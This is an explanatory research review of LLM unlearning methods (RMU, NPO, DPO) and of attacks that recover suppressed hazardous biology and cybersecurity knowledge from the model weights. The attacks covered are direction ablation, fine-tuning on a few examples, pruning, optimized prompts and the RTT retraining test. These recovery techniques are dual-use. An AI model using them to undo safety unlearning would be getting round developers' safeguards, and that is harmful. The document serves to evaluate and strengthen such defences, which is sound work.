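If RMU had fully achieved its training goal, every activation on hazardous text would equal c·u. Removing the direction u would then leave zero for every token, and later layers would have no information about the question. But ablation restored most of the accuracy, so the edited layers must mainly add the junk to the existing activations rather than replace them.

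One likely reason the later layers can't use that information is that models of this type rescale every activation to a standard length before each step of computation. Suppose the useful part of an activation has length 1 and the junk, at right angles to it, has length 10. The total length is √101, about 10, so after rescaling the useful part is about a tenth of its usual size. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that length matters and direction doesn't, but it is an inference from the models' design, and neither group tested it directly.

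The first half of the account, in which the model detects a hazardous topic and then adds the junk, is also partly inferred. Arditi and Chughtai observed the junk on hazardous prompts, and the near-normal MMLU scores imply that little of it appears elsewhere, but they did not find the neurons that detect the topic. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes a method that deliberately builds a similar mechanism. When a feature that responds to the unwanted subject is active, the method injects a large vector into the activations. The researchers think this may lower multiple-choice accuracy by pushing the activations outside their usual range. The similarity makes the account of RMU more plausible but doesn't test what RMU's own weights do.

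Arditi and Chughtai also did not train a probe on the model after ablation. If the account is right, such a probe should again recover the answer from the later layers.

### Later checks on the mechanism

Two studies from November 2026 tested more of these steps. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) returned to the published RMU version of Zephyr and its 1,273 biology questions. Linear probes predicted the answer letter with 67% accuracy in the original model and 33% in the RMU model. The accuracy in the original model shows that this kind of probe works on these questions when the computation is intact.

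They also tried a probe that judges whether a given option is correct instead of predicting a letter. It reached 63% accuracy on the original model and 48% on the RMU model. They give 25% as the chance level for their probes. The result suggests that RMU leaves more readable information than the letter probes had found, but some of that information may be cues in the wording of the options rather than knowledge of biology.

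Sharma and Trivedi restored the original layers one at a time to see what the edits had destroyed. The RMU model scored 30% and the original 65%. Restoring only the first of the three edited layers raised accuracy to 63%, restoring only the second raised it to 62%, and restoring only the third raised it to 47%. The model with only its first layer restored still used the edited second and third layers, so those edits can't have destroyed much of the knowledge needed to answer the questions. The result from restoring only the second layer suggests the same about the edits to the first. Unless the layers hold duplicate copies of the same facts, this is evidence against the idea that repurposing neurons destroyed much of the model's biology knowledge.

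In another experiment, Sharma and Trivedi ran the original model on a question and copied all of its activations into the RMU model at an early layer, which restored accuracy to about 63%. They then shuffled the answer options in the original model's copy of the question. The RMU model chose the letter that was correct in the shuffled version, and they concluded that the copied activations had contained the answer. But those activations also contain the question, including the new order of the options. The RMU model's later layers may have worked out the answer, with or without help from facts that the original model's early layers had already retrieved. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it is weak evidence either way.

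Their last experiment used only the RMU model, without the original. They averaged the RMU model's activations on some of the WMDP biology questions, subtracted its average on MMLU questions, and removed the resulting direction at one layer. Accuracy on 891 held-out biology questions rose from 31% to 49%, while MMLU accuracy stayed about the same. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. An attacker with only the unlearned model could do this, and the improvement must come from knowledge in that model.

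None of these experiments included a model that had never learned the hazardous biology. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) provided that control on a small scale, using 156 invented people and their birthplaces. One version of Qwen3-0.6B learned 108 of the birthplaces and then went through RMU to forget 48 of them. Another version never learned those 48. Linear probes picked the correct city out of twelve 10% of the time in both versions, so by this test RMU had removed the facts completely.

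Kaleem then fine-tuned the models on half of the 48 people and tested them on the other half, whose birthplaces could not be inferred from the first half. The RMU model improved much more than the model that had never learned the birthplaces, so it must have kept some information about them that the probes missed.

This is the clearest demonstration of the disagreement, but it comes from a single RMU run that only just met Kaleem's standard for general ability, and RMU failed altogether on a second model, GPT-2. Kaleem also applied RMU about three quarters of the way through the network rather than near the beginning, so the model may have retrieved a fact before the edited layers could interfere. The logit lens found a partial trace of the answers in the middle layers, as expected if the layers before the edit still work.

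### Unlearning or robust refusal?

One of the researchers behind RMU replied in the comments on Arditi and Chughtai's post that the WMDP paper mostly considered attackers who use a model through a company's interface and never have its weights. Such an attacker may be able to pay the company to fine-tune the model on harmful data, but the company can apply RMU after that fine-tuning and before it serves the model. The researcher said the paper had examined only probing and GCG for this reason. The team later commented that the paper had acknowledged the weakness against attackers with full access and demonstrated it with the fine-tuning experiment.

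That is a fair description of the paper, and ablation is no use to someone who can only send prompts. But Li and colleagues used probes, which also require access to the weights, to find out whether the knowledge was still in the model. The ablation result contradicts their conclusion, whatever access an attacker has.

The same reply raised the question of whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. It suggested the term "circuit breaking", which a team including three of the WMDP paper's authors had used for an extension of RMU that covers a wider range of harms. Arditi and Chughtai's side answered that refusal works like a classifier in front of the model and leaves the capability intact, so a prompt that fools the classifier gets through. Unlearning and circuit breaking, they said, are meant to interfere with the capability itself.

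RMU falls between removing knowledge and training a model to refuse. It disrupts the model's computation, and a model that writes gibberish is harder to persuade to help than one that writes an apology. But the disruption seems to depend on the model recognizing the topic, much as refusal does, and most of the biology knowledge remains. Judged by how much information it removes from the weights, RMU as applied to Zephyr is closer to refusal.

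## Late 2024: five recovery methods applied to the same three models

Later in 2024, Łucki and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Princeton applied five recovery methods to three versions of Zephyr-7B. The methods were the logit lens, fine-tuning, direction ablation, pruning and optimized prompts. The first version was the published RMU model. The researchers made the second with NPO, another unlearning method. For the third, they used DPO, a common way of training chat models, to teach the model to refuse hazardous questions. The DPO model served as a baseline because unlearning is supposed to be harder to undo than refusal.

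The main results are all forced-choice accuracies on the same WMDP biology questions, so we can directly compare methods that read a model's internals with methods that change the model. Lynch and colleagues' tests of the Harry Potter model did not allow this comparison.

The researchers base their claim that unlearning resists probing on the logit lens and on Li and colleagues' earlier probes of RMU. They trained no linear probes themselves.

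### How DPO and NPO work

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. To build the pairs, Łucki and colleagues had a small version of GPT-4o write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from the biology papers in the WMDP forget set, and as many from the retain set. For a hazardous question, the preferred response was one of 80 refusals and the rejected response was the correct letter and answer. For a harmless question, the two were swapped.

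For any response y, let r(y) be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. On a hazardous question, DPO minimizes

L_DPO = −(1/β) · log σ(β log r(refusal) − β log r(answer))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely than it used to be, or the answer less likely.

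Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, dropped the preferred response and kept only the part about the answer:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β log r(answer)) = (2/β) · log(1 + r(answer)^β)

NPO therefore pushes the model away from an answer without giving it a replacement. Gradient ascent, an older method with the same aim, trains the model to predict the forget set worse. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent quickly ruins a model's general abilities, because it keeps pushing at full strength on answers that the model has already stopped giving. Differentiating the NPO loss shows that NPO's push weakens instead. Its strength relative to gradient ascent is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which is 1 at the start of training and approaches 0 as r shrinks.

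How soon NPO's push against an answer weakens depends on β, which Łucki and colleagues set to 0.05. At that value, the push is still 83% as strong as at the start when the answer has become a thousand times less likely, so their NPO is fairly close to gradient ascent. In pilot runs, it ruined the model. They then added a retain loss, which trains the model to keep giving good responses to harmless biology questions and in ordinary conversations.

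The RMU model was trained on the text of scientific papers, while the NPO and DPO models were trained on multiple-choice questions like those in the test. Training on these questions directly lowers the probability of the correct letter, which is what forced-choice accuracy measures, so the DPO model scores close to chance even when the scorer ignores its refusals.

The effect of such training can be superficial. Łucki and colleagues first trained a DPO model only on prompts in the *chat template*, the standard markers for where the user's message to a chat model starts and ends. The model scored 28.7% on the biology questions with the template and 46.8% without it. For the final models, they used the template in half of the training examples.

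### Results in biology

The pruning method estimates how much each weight matters for hazardous text and for the general questions in MMLU, then sets to zero the weights that matter only for hazardous text. In an unlearned model, these should include many of the weights that block the answers. Pruning removed 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. Setting weights to zero can't teach a model any biology, so any gain must come from knowledge it already had.

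The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in percent, with the recovered share in brackets. The original Zephyr scored 64.4%. The fine-tuning row shows accuracy after fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set.

| Method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Fine-tuning | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
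| Direction ablation | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |

RMU had lowered accuracy by 34.5 points. The logit lens recovered 1.9 of those points, fine-tuning recovered 32.5, and ablation recovered slightly more than 34.5. Prompts optimized with an enhanced version of the GCG search also recovered a large part of the lost accuracy in all three models.

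The logit lens reached 66.2% on the original model, so the method works on these questions before unlearning. Using 66.2% as the ceiling instead of 64.4% would lower its recovered shares by at most about three percentage points.

RMU's gain of 1.9 points is too small to count as a finding, because it comes from picking the best of 32 layers. In a repeat of the test with the chat template, the best layer scored 31.7%, the same as the model's own answers.

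### RMU moves from first place to last

RMU is the most thoroughly unlearned of the three models when measured with the logit lens, and DPO the least, but RMU ranks last when the models are tested with fine-tuning, ablation and pruning. A developer who relied on the logit lens would therefore have rejected DPO, which is ordinary refusal training, and chosen the model whose knowledge is easiest to restore.

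All four methods recover a smaller share from NPO than from DPO. They differ only in where they rank RMU, the model in which unlearning stops the answer from being computed at all.

In the DPO model, decoding a middle layer with the logit lens gives the right letter much more often than the final output does. The model apparently still works out many of the answers and then suppresses them in its later layers. The RMU model has no such answers to decode, because the junk keeps its later layers from computing them until ablation removes the junk. Fine-tuning presumably trains the model to stop adding it.

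With the chat template, how well the ranking holds up depends on the method. Ablation still recovered the most from RMU (98%), followed by DPO (65%) and NPO (48%). Fine-tuning recovered nearly the same amount from RMU (90%) and DPO (92%). The logit lens again recovered nothing from RMU and 62% from DPO, but its result for NPO fell to 7%. These results support the finding that changing RMU recovers far more than reading it with the logit lens, but not the claim that RMU is easier to fine-tune back than a model trained to refuse.

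The table doesn't settle whether ablation or fine-tuning is more sensitive. Ablation scored 2.3 points higher on RMU, and fine-tuning scored 2.3 points higher on NPO. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so neither gap is strong evidence of a difference. Fine-tuning scored 6.6 points higher on DPO, but Łucki and colleagues report 56.1% for that model in a separate set of ablation runs, rather than 50.7%, which nearly closes the gap. Fine-tuning also used only five training examples, and it gets stronger with more.

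### What the models were fine-tuned on

Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology, raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO. This recovered 92%, 80% and 66% of the accuracy lost in unlearning, respectively. MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models returned to the original model's accuracy.

The NPO model recovered more from ten harmless examples than from five hazardous ones, and it recovered fully with a thousand harmless examples. The 51% in the table therefore reflects how few examples that attack used and doesn't show that half of the knowledge was gone.

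Łucki and colleagues describe the ten examples as unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. The examples are still about biology, but ten can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions about pathogens. The result with 1,000 examples is weaker evidence, because training on that much biology might itself raise the test score and the study had no control model.

The researchers also used different example formats, fine-tuning RMU on plain text but NPO and DPO on multiple-choice questions with their correct answers, even when the source was Wikipedia. This trained NPO and DPO on the format of the test. RMU recovered the most after ten examples without that advantage, which strengthens the evidence that it resists fine-tuning poorly.

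Fine-tuning on text less related to the unlearned material may recover less of it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) trained its own RMU, NPO and DPO versions of Zephyr and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text with similar settings. Accuracy stayed well below the original model's for all three. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and fine-tuned it on three everyday tasks: solving school mathematics problems, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and rating the tone of film reviews. WMDP accuracy was 32% before fine-tuning and between 32% and 36% afterward.

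These results seem to conflict with the quick recovery from ten biology examples. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning trains an RMU model to stop producing junk only if the training text sets the junk off. General biology text would do so, since Łucki and colleagues found that even a question about protecting oneself from bacteria made the RMU model's answer decay into nonsense after a few lines. A mathematics problem wouldn't set it off, so training on mathematics would leave the junk in place. Nobody has tested this directly in these models. If it is right, a tester who fine-tunes an RMU model on mathematics and sees no recovery has learned very little about what knowledge remains in the model.

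### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity results are less reliable because unlearning had less to remove. The original Zephyr scored 42.6%, and unlearning lowered this by 14.9 points with RMU, 9.9 with NPO and 9.1 with DPO. The researchers trained separate NPO and DPO models for this subject.

| Method | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 30.0 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
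| Fine-tuning | 41.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Direction ablation | 41.6 | 23.4 | 36.9 |
| Pruning | 41.8 | 33.1 | 33.6 |

Results for the RMU model are much the same as in biology. The logit lens recovers about 15% of what the model lost, while fine-tuning, ablation and pruning each recover between 93% and 95%. Fine-tuning also recovers 74% of what the NPO model lost and 71% of what the DPO model lost, but pruning recovers almost nothing in either. Unlike in biology, NPO looks best under the logit lens, where even its best layer scores lower than the model's own answers. RMU again comes last once the tester changes the model.

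*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the RMU result. In that paper, fine-tuning an RMU version of Zephyr on the retain set raised its score on the cybersecurity questions from 27.0% to 42.4%. The original model scored 44.6%.

The 23.4% for NPO under ablation is a failure of the test, because removing a direction at every layer broke the model. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 55.2% to 25.6%, close to chance. When the researchers instead removed a single direction at layer 15, the model still worked, scoring 55.4% on MMLU. Its cybersecurity score was 35.0%, a small recovery of 2.3 points.

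Unlearning itself can do the same damage. The NPO version of Zephyr in *Distance Is Not Enough* scored 25.1% on MMLU before any attack. Fine-tuning it on the retain set raised its cybersecurity accuracy only from 24.5% to 24.6%, so by that measure alone the unlearning would seem nearly perfect.

### What a tester needs for each method

All five methods assume a tester who has the model's weights. Beyond that, Łucki and colleagues list what each one requires:

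| Method | Original model | Forget data | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Not needed | Not needed | Reads activations |
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Optional, but helps | Changes weights |
| Direction ablation | Optional, but helps | Optional, but helps | Changes activations |
| Pruning | Not needed | Optional, but helps | Changes weights |
| Optimized prompts | Needed | Prompts that the model refuses are enough | Changes the prompt |

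The logit lens is the least demanding of the five methods, but it also recovered the least knowledge from the RMU model. Fine-tuning is almost as undemanding, since it takes some computing power and a few examples of harmless text but no knowledge of how the unlearning method works.

Ablation usually works better with the original model, but the researchers also tried it without, using either Wikipedia text or MMLU questions as the harmless contrast. For RMU, this raised biology accuracy to 52.5% and 54.6%, compared with 64.9% in the same experiment with the original model. An outsider with only the published RMU weights could recover roughly two thirds to three quarters of the lost accuracy without any training.

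For NPO, the direction based on Wikipedia text did better (49.4%) than the one based on the original model (45.7%). For DPO, the directions based on MMLU questions and on the original model both reached 56.1%. The original model is therefore not always the best reference, so a tester who has it should still try others.

The choice of direction can matter as much as the choice of method. For RMU, the researchers also tried removing the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. This gave 53.7% with the chat template and 34.1% without it. A tester who tried it only without the template would have reported that ablation barely works on RMU.

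### Does NPO remove more?

Łucki and colleagues write that "NPO shows signs of deep unlearning", meaning that it may remove knowledge from the weights rather than hide it. They base this on its resistance to fine-tuning, ablation and pruning in biology, and suggest further work on methods related to gradient ascent. They add that NPO damaged general abilities more.

On MMLU, the original Zephyr scored 58.1%, the RMU model 57.1%, the NPO model 52.1% and the DPO model 49.7%. NPO lowered the score much more than RMU did. But DPO lowered it even further and was easier to reverse than NPO, so damage to the model alone doesn't explain NPO's resistance.

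MMLU scores probably understate how much unlearning damages a model's general abilities. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, the NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 72% on MMLU and the RMU version 76%. But on school mathematics problems that require a written solution, the NPO version scored zero and the RMU version 90%. An NPO model can evidently still do well on multiple-choice questions after losing much of its ability to write.

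The evidence for deeper removal is weak, mainly because fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set restored the knowledge. Either the knowledge was still in the weights, or it was easy to learn from general biology, in which case the benchmark would be a poor test of hazardous knowledge.

Results from Fan and colleagues make it less likely that the model relearned the facts. They fine-tuned the NPO version of Qwen2.5-14B on the same three everyday tasks that had hardly affected RMU. Its WMDP accuracy rose from 36% to 60% after the mathematics problems, to 70% after the sentence comparisons and to 53% after the film reviews. Training on the hazardous papers in the forget set raised it to 69%. Comparing sentences can't teach a model about pathogens, yet it restored as much accuracy as those papers did. In that experiment, NPO had suppressed a large amount of knowledge without removing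 it.

On the same model, RMU was more robust than NPO to fine-tuning on the everyday tasks but less robust to fine-tuning on the forget set, where it rose to 79%. Which method looks more robust therefore depends on the fine-tuning data the tester picks.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) relays the explanation that plain NPO is fragile because it leaves the weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss, where a small change in almost any direction can undo the unlearning. This fits the recovery after unrelated training, but it doesn't explain why ablation and pruning recovered so little in Zephyr.

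A better explanation for those two is that NPO's changes are spread out. For RMU, Łucki and colleagues recovered everything by removing directions at just the three layers that RMU had edited, and reached 56.7% with layer 7 alone. For NPO and DPO, the best single layer was layer 15, and removing its direction brought accuracy only to about 38%. If the obstruction is spread over many layers and lies only partly along one direction in each, ablation will remove only some of it. Ablation will also do more harm, and NPO's MMLU accuracy fell from 52.1% to 45.6% under it. The 45% recovered share is then a lower limit on what the model still knows.

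Dang and colleagues ran ablation on two other NPO versions of Zephyr, which differed in their retain loss. Biology accuracy rose from 28.8% to 62.4% in one and from 27.0% to 61.0% in the other, recovering 94% and 91% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Their RMU model recovered 99%, so NPO's unlearning appeared almost as shallow as RMU's. They also applied the logit lens, but only at the last layer, where it gave about 28% for both NPO models. At that layer it does little more than repeat the model's own answer, so it can't show whether the middle layers had computed the right one.

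Their training differed from the earlier study's, which may explain the change. For every method, including NPO, they updated only three early layers, the same ones that RMU edits. Łucki and colleagues list no such restriction in their NPO settings. With later layers untouched, an NPO model should fail in much the same way as an RMU model and be about as easy to repair. How well a model withstands ablation may therefore depend more on which layers its developers trained than on which loss they chose.

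## Late 2024: testing whether fine-tuning uncovers knowledge or teaches it

When fine-tuning on the removed subject restores a model's accuracy, the training may have uncovered knowledge that unlearning had hidden, or it may have taught the model the answers. Łucki and colleagues lowered the risk of teaching the answers by using as few as ten harmless examples, but they had no control model for measuring how much those examples had taught.

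In October 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a test that trains on the removed subject but avoids teaching the answers.

### Training on some facts and testing others

The test uses facts that the developer wants to remove and that don't help anyone guess one another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't tell anyone that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. The tester randomly splits these facts into two sets, T and V, and the developer applies unlearning to both. An attacker then trains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. Deeb and Roger call this attack RTT, for "retraining on T".

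Training on T can't teach the model the facts in V. But the same unlearning procedure acted on both sets, so training that restores the model's answers to questions from T may also restore its answers to questions from V. If it does, the facts in V were still in the weights.

The test rests on their definition of removal, under which the unlearned weights must not depend on the correct answer. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure, then U has removed the answer if and only if

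I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information. In the World Health Organization example, this means nobody could tell from the unlearned weights whether the training data gave its founding year as 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a stand-in. High accuracy means the weights must contain information about the answers. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower limit on how much. For four equally likely options and an accuracy of p, it is

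2 − H(p) − (1 − p) · log₂ 3 bits per question

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The limit is zero at 25% accuracy and about 0.4 bits at 60%, out of a possible 2 bits. Low accuracy gives no such guarantee, because the attack may simply have been a poor one. The developer's goal is therefore to find the unlearning procedure that gives the lowest accuracy on V under the best possible attack, and RTT is only one candidate for that attack.

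### The facts and the unlearned models

Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | How the model learned the facts | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their years | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Groups of subjects that share little information | Pretraining | Five other groups of MMLU subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining | Educational web text |
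| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU subjects |

WMDP needed heavy filtering because some of its questions repeat a fact or test the same skill with different numbers. The filter removed these, along with many that only looked similar, and left 785 of the 3,260 questions, enough for five splits of 157. In every dataset, four splits (628 questions) served as T and one as V, and the researchers ran each attack twice with different choices of V.

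Most experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Random Incorrect Answer trains the model on false statements. For example, if the correct birth year for a fictional person, Aidan Li, is 1965 and the other options are 1958, 1961 and 1994, the model is trained on three statements, each giving one of the wrong years.

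GPT-4o rewrote the questions as plain statements for unlearning, while RTT and the final test used multiple-choice questions. This difference in format tests whether unlearning affects the fact itself or only one way of asking about it. In the main comparison, each method could lower accuracy on the retain set by at most 5% of its original value.

### Recovery of pretrained facts

On the three datasets of pretrained facts, RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy considerably, and Random Incorrect Answer lowered it less. RTT then brought accuracy on V close to its original level for every method. The Recovery Rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's after the same attack, was above 88% in every case.

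The 5% limit doesn't explain this failure. On Years, Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that retain-set accuracy fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and RTT still recovered much of the forgotten material. They also attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr, and RTT restored most of its lost accuracy on WMDP-Deduped.

The figure of 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because the Recovery Rate gives credit for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% after RTT. A model that had lost every fact would score 25% by guessing, for a Recovery Rate of 25 ÷ 60, or 42%. A Recovery Rate of 88% means an accuracy of 52.8%. Subtracting the 25 points from both accuracies gives

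(52.8 − 25) ÷ (60 − 25) = 79%

If the original model scored 40%, guessing would give a Recovery Rate of 63%, and the same correction would lower 88% to 68%. The attack still recovers most of the knowledge in both examples, so the conclusion holds, but the 88% isn't the share of facts recovered.

The same problem affects a claim in a post about the paper. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, wrote that no technique came close to halving accuracy after retraining. Halving an accuracy of 60% would leave 30%, which is close to the score from guessing. A method could remove more than half of the knowledge above chance and still fall well short of halving accuracy.

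### How the attack was tuned

Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, with six passes over T for each. They used accuracy on the questions in V both to choose the best pass and learning rate and to report the final score, which favors the attacker.

If a model guesses on 157 questions, its accuracy varies around 25% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If it guessed afresh after every pass, then taking the best of six passes, averaging two runs and taking the best of six learning rates would give about 31% on average, by a rough calculation. Successive versions of one model give similar answers, so the real increase should be smaller.

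The researchers ran RTT on a model that had never seen the invented birthdays, and the highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%. Choosing the best-scoring settings could explain that result by itself, so there is no sign that training on T taught the model anything about V. Inflating accuracy by up to six points matters little to the main result, because six points is small next to the gap between guessing and the original accuracy, and because the original model benefited from the same selection. It would matter for a method that seemed to leave only a few points of knowledge behind. The researchers could have avoided the problem by choosing the settings on a third set of questions.

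The attack's hyperparameters need some tuning, since the wrong learning rate can make hidden knowledge look absent. Deeb and Roger found this with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. When they searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, RTT brought the RepNoise model to about the same accuracy as the original model after fine-tuning.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

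On the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high Recovery Rate, but gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, or up to about 31% with the best settings. These two methods seem to have removed most of the information.

In the first version of the paper, RTT did recover most of the birthdays after those two methods. A conference reviewer's question then revealed that some names in the dataset appeared more than once with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates and repeated the experiments, RTT no longer recovered most of the birthdays. The results for pretrained facts did not change.

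They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A commenter on Roger's post suggested instead that because random birthdays are unrelated, the model stores each in isolation, which makes them easier to erase and harder for RTT to recover. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events are also fairly isolated, yet Years behaved like WMDP and MMLU. That favors the first explanation, but it is hard to be sure with only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

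A stress test makes it less likely that RTT is just bad at recovering birthdays in general. Deeb and Roger trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts stored in the first half could not have changed. The retain set was other invented birthdays, which forced the model to hide particular people's birthdays rather than all birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and to 82% on the retained ones.

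RTT quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, so the attack can recover fine-tuned facts that are still in the model, even if its outputs selectively conceal them. But the recovered share is only (83 − 35) ÷ (98 − 35), or 76%, although the first half of the model still held everything it had learned. A similar shortfall in other experiments is therefore poor evidence that unlearning removed anything.

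The result for birthdays also casts doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, which test unlearning on invented facts that researchers add by fine-tuning. A method may remove such facts but fail to remove knowledge from pretraining. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, fine-tuning on indirectly related data recovered little on TOFU. The strongest attack there fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together, so its training data contained the answers and might have taught them to the model rather than uncovered them.

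### Training on loosely related text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, from June 2024, had already tried another way to avoid teaching the answers, which was to train on text that was related to the test questions but did not answer them. For 15 WMDP questions, GPT-4 wrote general background on the viruses, software and other subjects in them, and a second step removed any text that revealed an answer.

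They then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the written replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 5.92. After NPO, the model averaged 1, and fine-tuning on the background text raised the average to 5.08. Gradient ascent and gradient difference gave similar results.

To check that the training text did not reveal the target facts, they also fine-tuned models that had never learned those facts. On TOFU, the training text named one book by each invented author and the test asked for others. The control model never produced the missing titles, while the unlearned model did so in 20% to 40% of cases, depending on the length of training. In another control, training on general facts about Harry Potter did not make a model better at continuing passages from the books. The paper gives no such control for WMDP, where the claim that fine-tuning recovered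 knowledge depends on the filtering of the text.

A small experiment with lists of names suggests how this kind of recovery works. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on lists that often paired "Anthony" and "Mark", unlearned them, and then retrained the model on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". The probability of "Mark" after "Anthony" rose again, even though the new text did not contain "Mark". Unlearning had made both names less likely without removing the association between them. With the longest retraining, the pair returned in every test if it had originally appeared seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and never if only once. If this holds for real facts, fine-tuning attacks will tend to miss knowledge that a model learned only weakly.

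Fine-tuning also raised scores more when the training text was related to the forgotten material. After unlearning with gradient ascent, a model scored 24.7% on WMDP multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning it on relevant background text raised its score to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German. Fine-tuning on gibberish raised it only to 25.1%.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the fine-tuning text matters more than its topic for recovering unlearned knowledge. They made models unlearn ten invented authors from TOFU, then tested whether the models could still give the authors' full names. One attack fine-tuned the models on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other used questions asking for different authors' full names, worded much like the test. The second attack recovered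 more after each of three unlearning methods. When the models had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second attack quickly recovered forgotten names, while the first recovered none.

Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning mainly suppresses the repeated phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and affects the names themselves less, so training on the same phrasing lets the model produce the names again. When they paraphrased the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, this attack no longer worked. But paraphrasing may not be enough for pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger also unlearned facts in several wordings, and RTT still recovered the pretrained ones.

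If format matters this much, RTT is a well-designed attack, because T and V have the same format. The effect of format would also help explain why results for "unrelated" data vary so widely. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method, LLMU, but Fan and colleagues saw hardly any recovery when they trained an RMU model on mathematics.

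### Can the attack still teach something?

Feng and colleagues object that separating the facts may not be enough. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the authors in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about the authors before fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the questions. There are ten questions per author, so some of the rise may instead come from training and testing on questions about the same authors.

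The proper check is to fine-tune a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger had such a model for the birthdays but not for the other three datasets, which Llama 3 had learned in pretraining. Training on 628 WMDP questions could teach a model to favor, say, the longest option. That is much less likely on Years, where the options might be 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. RTT worked about as well on Years as on WMDP-Deduped, so such cues are unlikely to explain most of the recovery.

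A commenter on Roger's post raised a different possibility. If someone could cut every fact about Harry Potter out of a model, this might leave a hole of a particular shape, and a little training on the books might make the surrounding knowledge fit together again. Roger answered that the model isn't safe if an attacker can easily turn the hole back into the facts. The definition of removal leads to the same answer, because if the shape of the hole depends on the missing facts, the mutual information isn't zero.

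Another limit is that RTT tests whether a model picks the right letter, and other experiments found that this ability can return without the ability to write the answer. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, RMU lowered Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy from 51.8% to 30.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 48.1%. Its written answers hardly improved, from 1.89 to 2.24 on the ten-point scale, and most still repeated a single token. When the researchers first set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero and then fine-tuned the model, its written answers reached 4.84, though multiple-choice accuracy recovered only to 40.3%. The model therefore still had knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning had not brought out in its written answers. Feng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning restored accuracy on letters but not on the full text of the options, particularly for NPO models.

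### Why a probe cannot replace this test

Li and colleagues also tested their linear probes on held-out questions, so the probes were similarly protected against learning the answers from the test. But unlike RTT, a probe doesn't change the model's weights.

Deeb and Roger therefore expect probes to find information in the activations but not information that exists only in the weights. Training on T can make the model retrieve those facts again. The published RMU model fits this argument, since probes found almost nothing in it and RTT recovered most of what it had lost. In the comments on the post, Roger is also wary of judging unlearning with interpretability tools, especially if a developer has optimized the model against them, and trusts fine-tuning more to reveal knowledge that is present.

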